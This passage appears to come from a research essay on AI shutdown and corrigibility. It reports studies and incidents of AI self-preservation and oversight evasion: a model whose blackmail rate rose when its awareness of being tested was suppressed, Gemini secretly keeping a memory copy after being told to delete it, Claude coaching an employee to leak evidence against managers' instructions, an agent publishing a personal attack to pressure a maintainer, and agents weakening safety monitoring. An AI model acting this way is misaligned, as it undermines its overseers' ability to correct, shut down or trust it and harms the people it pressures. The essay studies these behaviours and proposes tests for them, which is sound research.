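A perfect score may also depend on the model recognising the test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested. This is still far below the 2025 rates, but it shows that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the test.

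The same report describes newer models in other simulated workplaces. In one, an operator asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been instructed to accept a shutdown gracefully, to finish its work and close down. Instead, the model first backed up its memory publicly, and when the operator told it to remove the backup, it secretly kept another copy. The operator's decision stood, but the agent tried to make it less final. This resembles the failure that Soares and colleagues' fourth requirement is meant to prevent, in which an agent stops but something it made carries on.

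Another case involved no shutdown but shows how an agent can act through a person when it can't act directly. Claude Opus 4.5, working as an assistant in a simulated version of Anthropic, believed the company had published a misleading safety result. Managers had told it to drop the matter, and it had no way to send its evidence outside the company. It then gave the evidence to a worried junior employee, kept her informed, and helped her write a message to researchers at other companies. It also told her repeatedly that she didn't have to act.

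The concern was legitimate, and most of the assistant's messages to her were individually reasonable. Lynch and colleagues therefore could not reliably count this kind of coaching automatically, and they give no rate for it. They also caution against ranking models by the rates they do give, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models.

A less visible form of influence would be biased advice. *Existential Indifference* describes a test by Migliarini and colleagues (2026) in which a model helps decide whether to replace one AI system with another. The model sometimes plays the current system and sometimes the proposed replacement. The researchers infer a bias towards self-preservation if it invents costs of switching when it would be replaced but dismisses the same costs when it would take over. Such biased advice resembles the example of the AI that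 reassures its guard more than blackmail does, because the decision-maker would see only what looked like ordinary advice.

Some related behaviour has occurred outside experiments. Lynch and colleagues report that an autonomous agent published a personal attack on the maintainer of a software library to pressure him into accepting a contribution of its that he had rejected. In October 2026, OpenAI described cases in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and said it had no satisfying explanation. None of these incidents shows an agent trying to prevent its own shutdown.

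### Testing an argument about utility functions

Experiments can test whether a particular language model behaves like the agents that Soares and colleagues or Thornley describe, but they can't refute the theorems about those agents. Even frequent resistance to shutdown wouldn't establish that a model behaves like them, because imitation or a misread instruction can produce the same action. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), which studies a small model's choices between continuing and stopping, likewise notes that a preference for continuing doesn't show that the model has an objective or intention of self-preservation.

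A model that never resists shutdown is also hard to interpret. It may be indifferent to shutdown, or its instructions may outweigh a reason to avoid it. It may also treat the shutdown as fictional, in which case even a utility maximiser would gain nothing by preventing it. Because the researchers supplied the goals in most of these tests, the results don't show how a model would act on a misaligned goal it had acquired in training.

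A better test of the theory would keep the wording and setting the same and change only how much the model loses through shutdown and how much it must give up to influence the decision. If the theory is right, the model should start to influence the guard once it has to give up little enough to do so. Cullen and colleagues came close to this test when they gave two small models written choices that stated, in numbers, what the model would lose and gain by changing a shutdown time. But those models chose from a list of actions and had no guard to persuade.

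An experiment with a real guard would face the problem that Lynch and colleagues had with the junior employee, because every message to the guard might be true and reasonable. Researchers could instead measure the guards' decisions. Some guards would see only independent evidence about the agent's conduct, while others would also read the agent's messages. The researchers would then check whether the messages made guards less likely to stop the agent when they should. This would apply Carey and Everitt's standard of vigilance.
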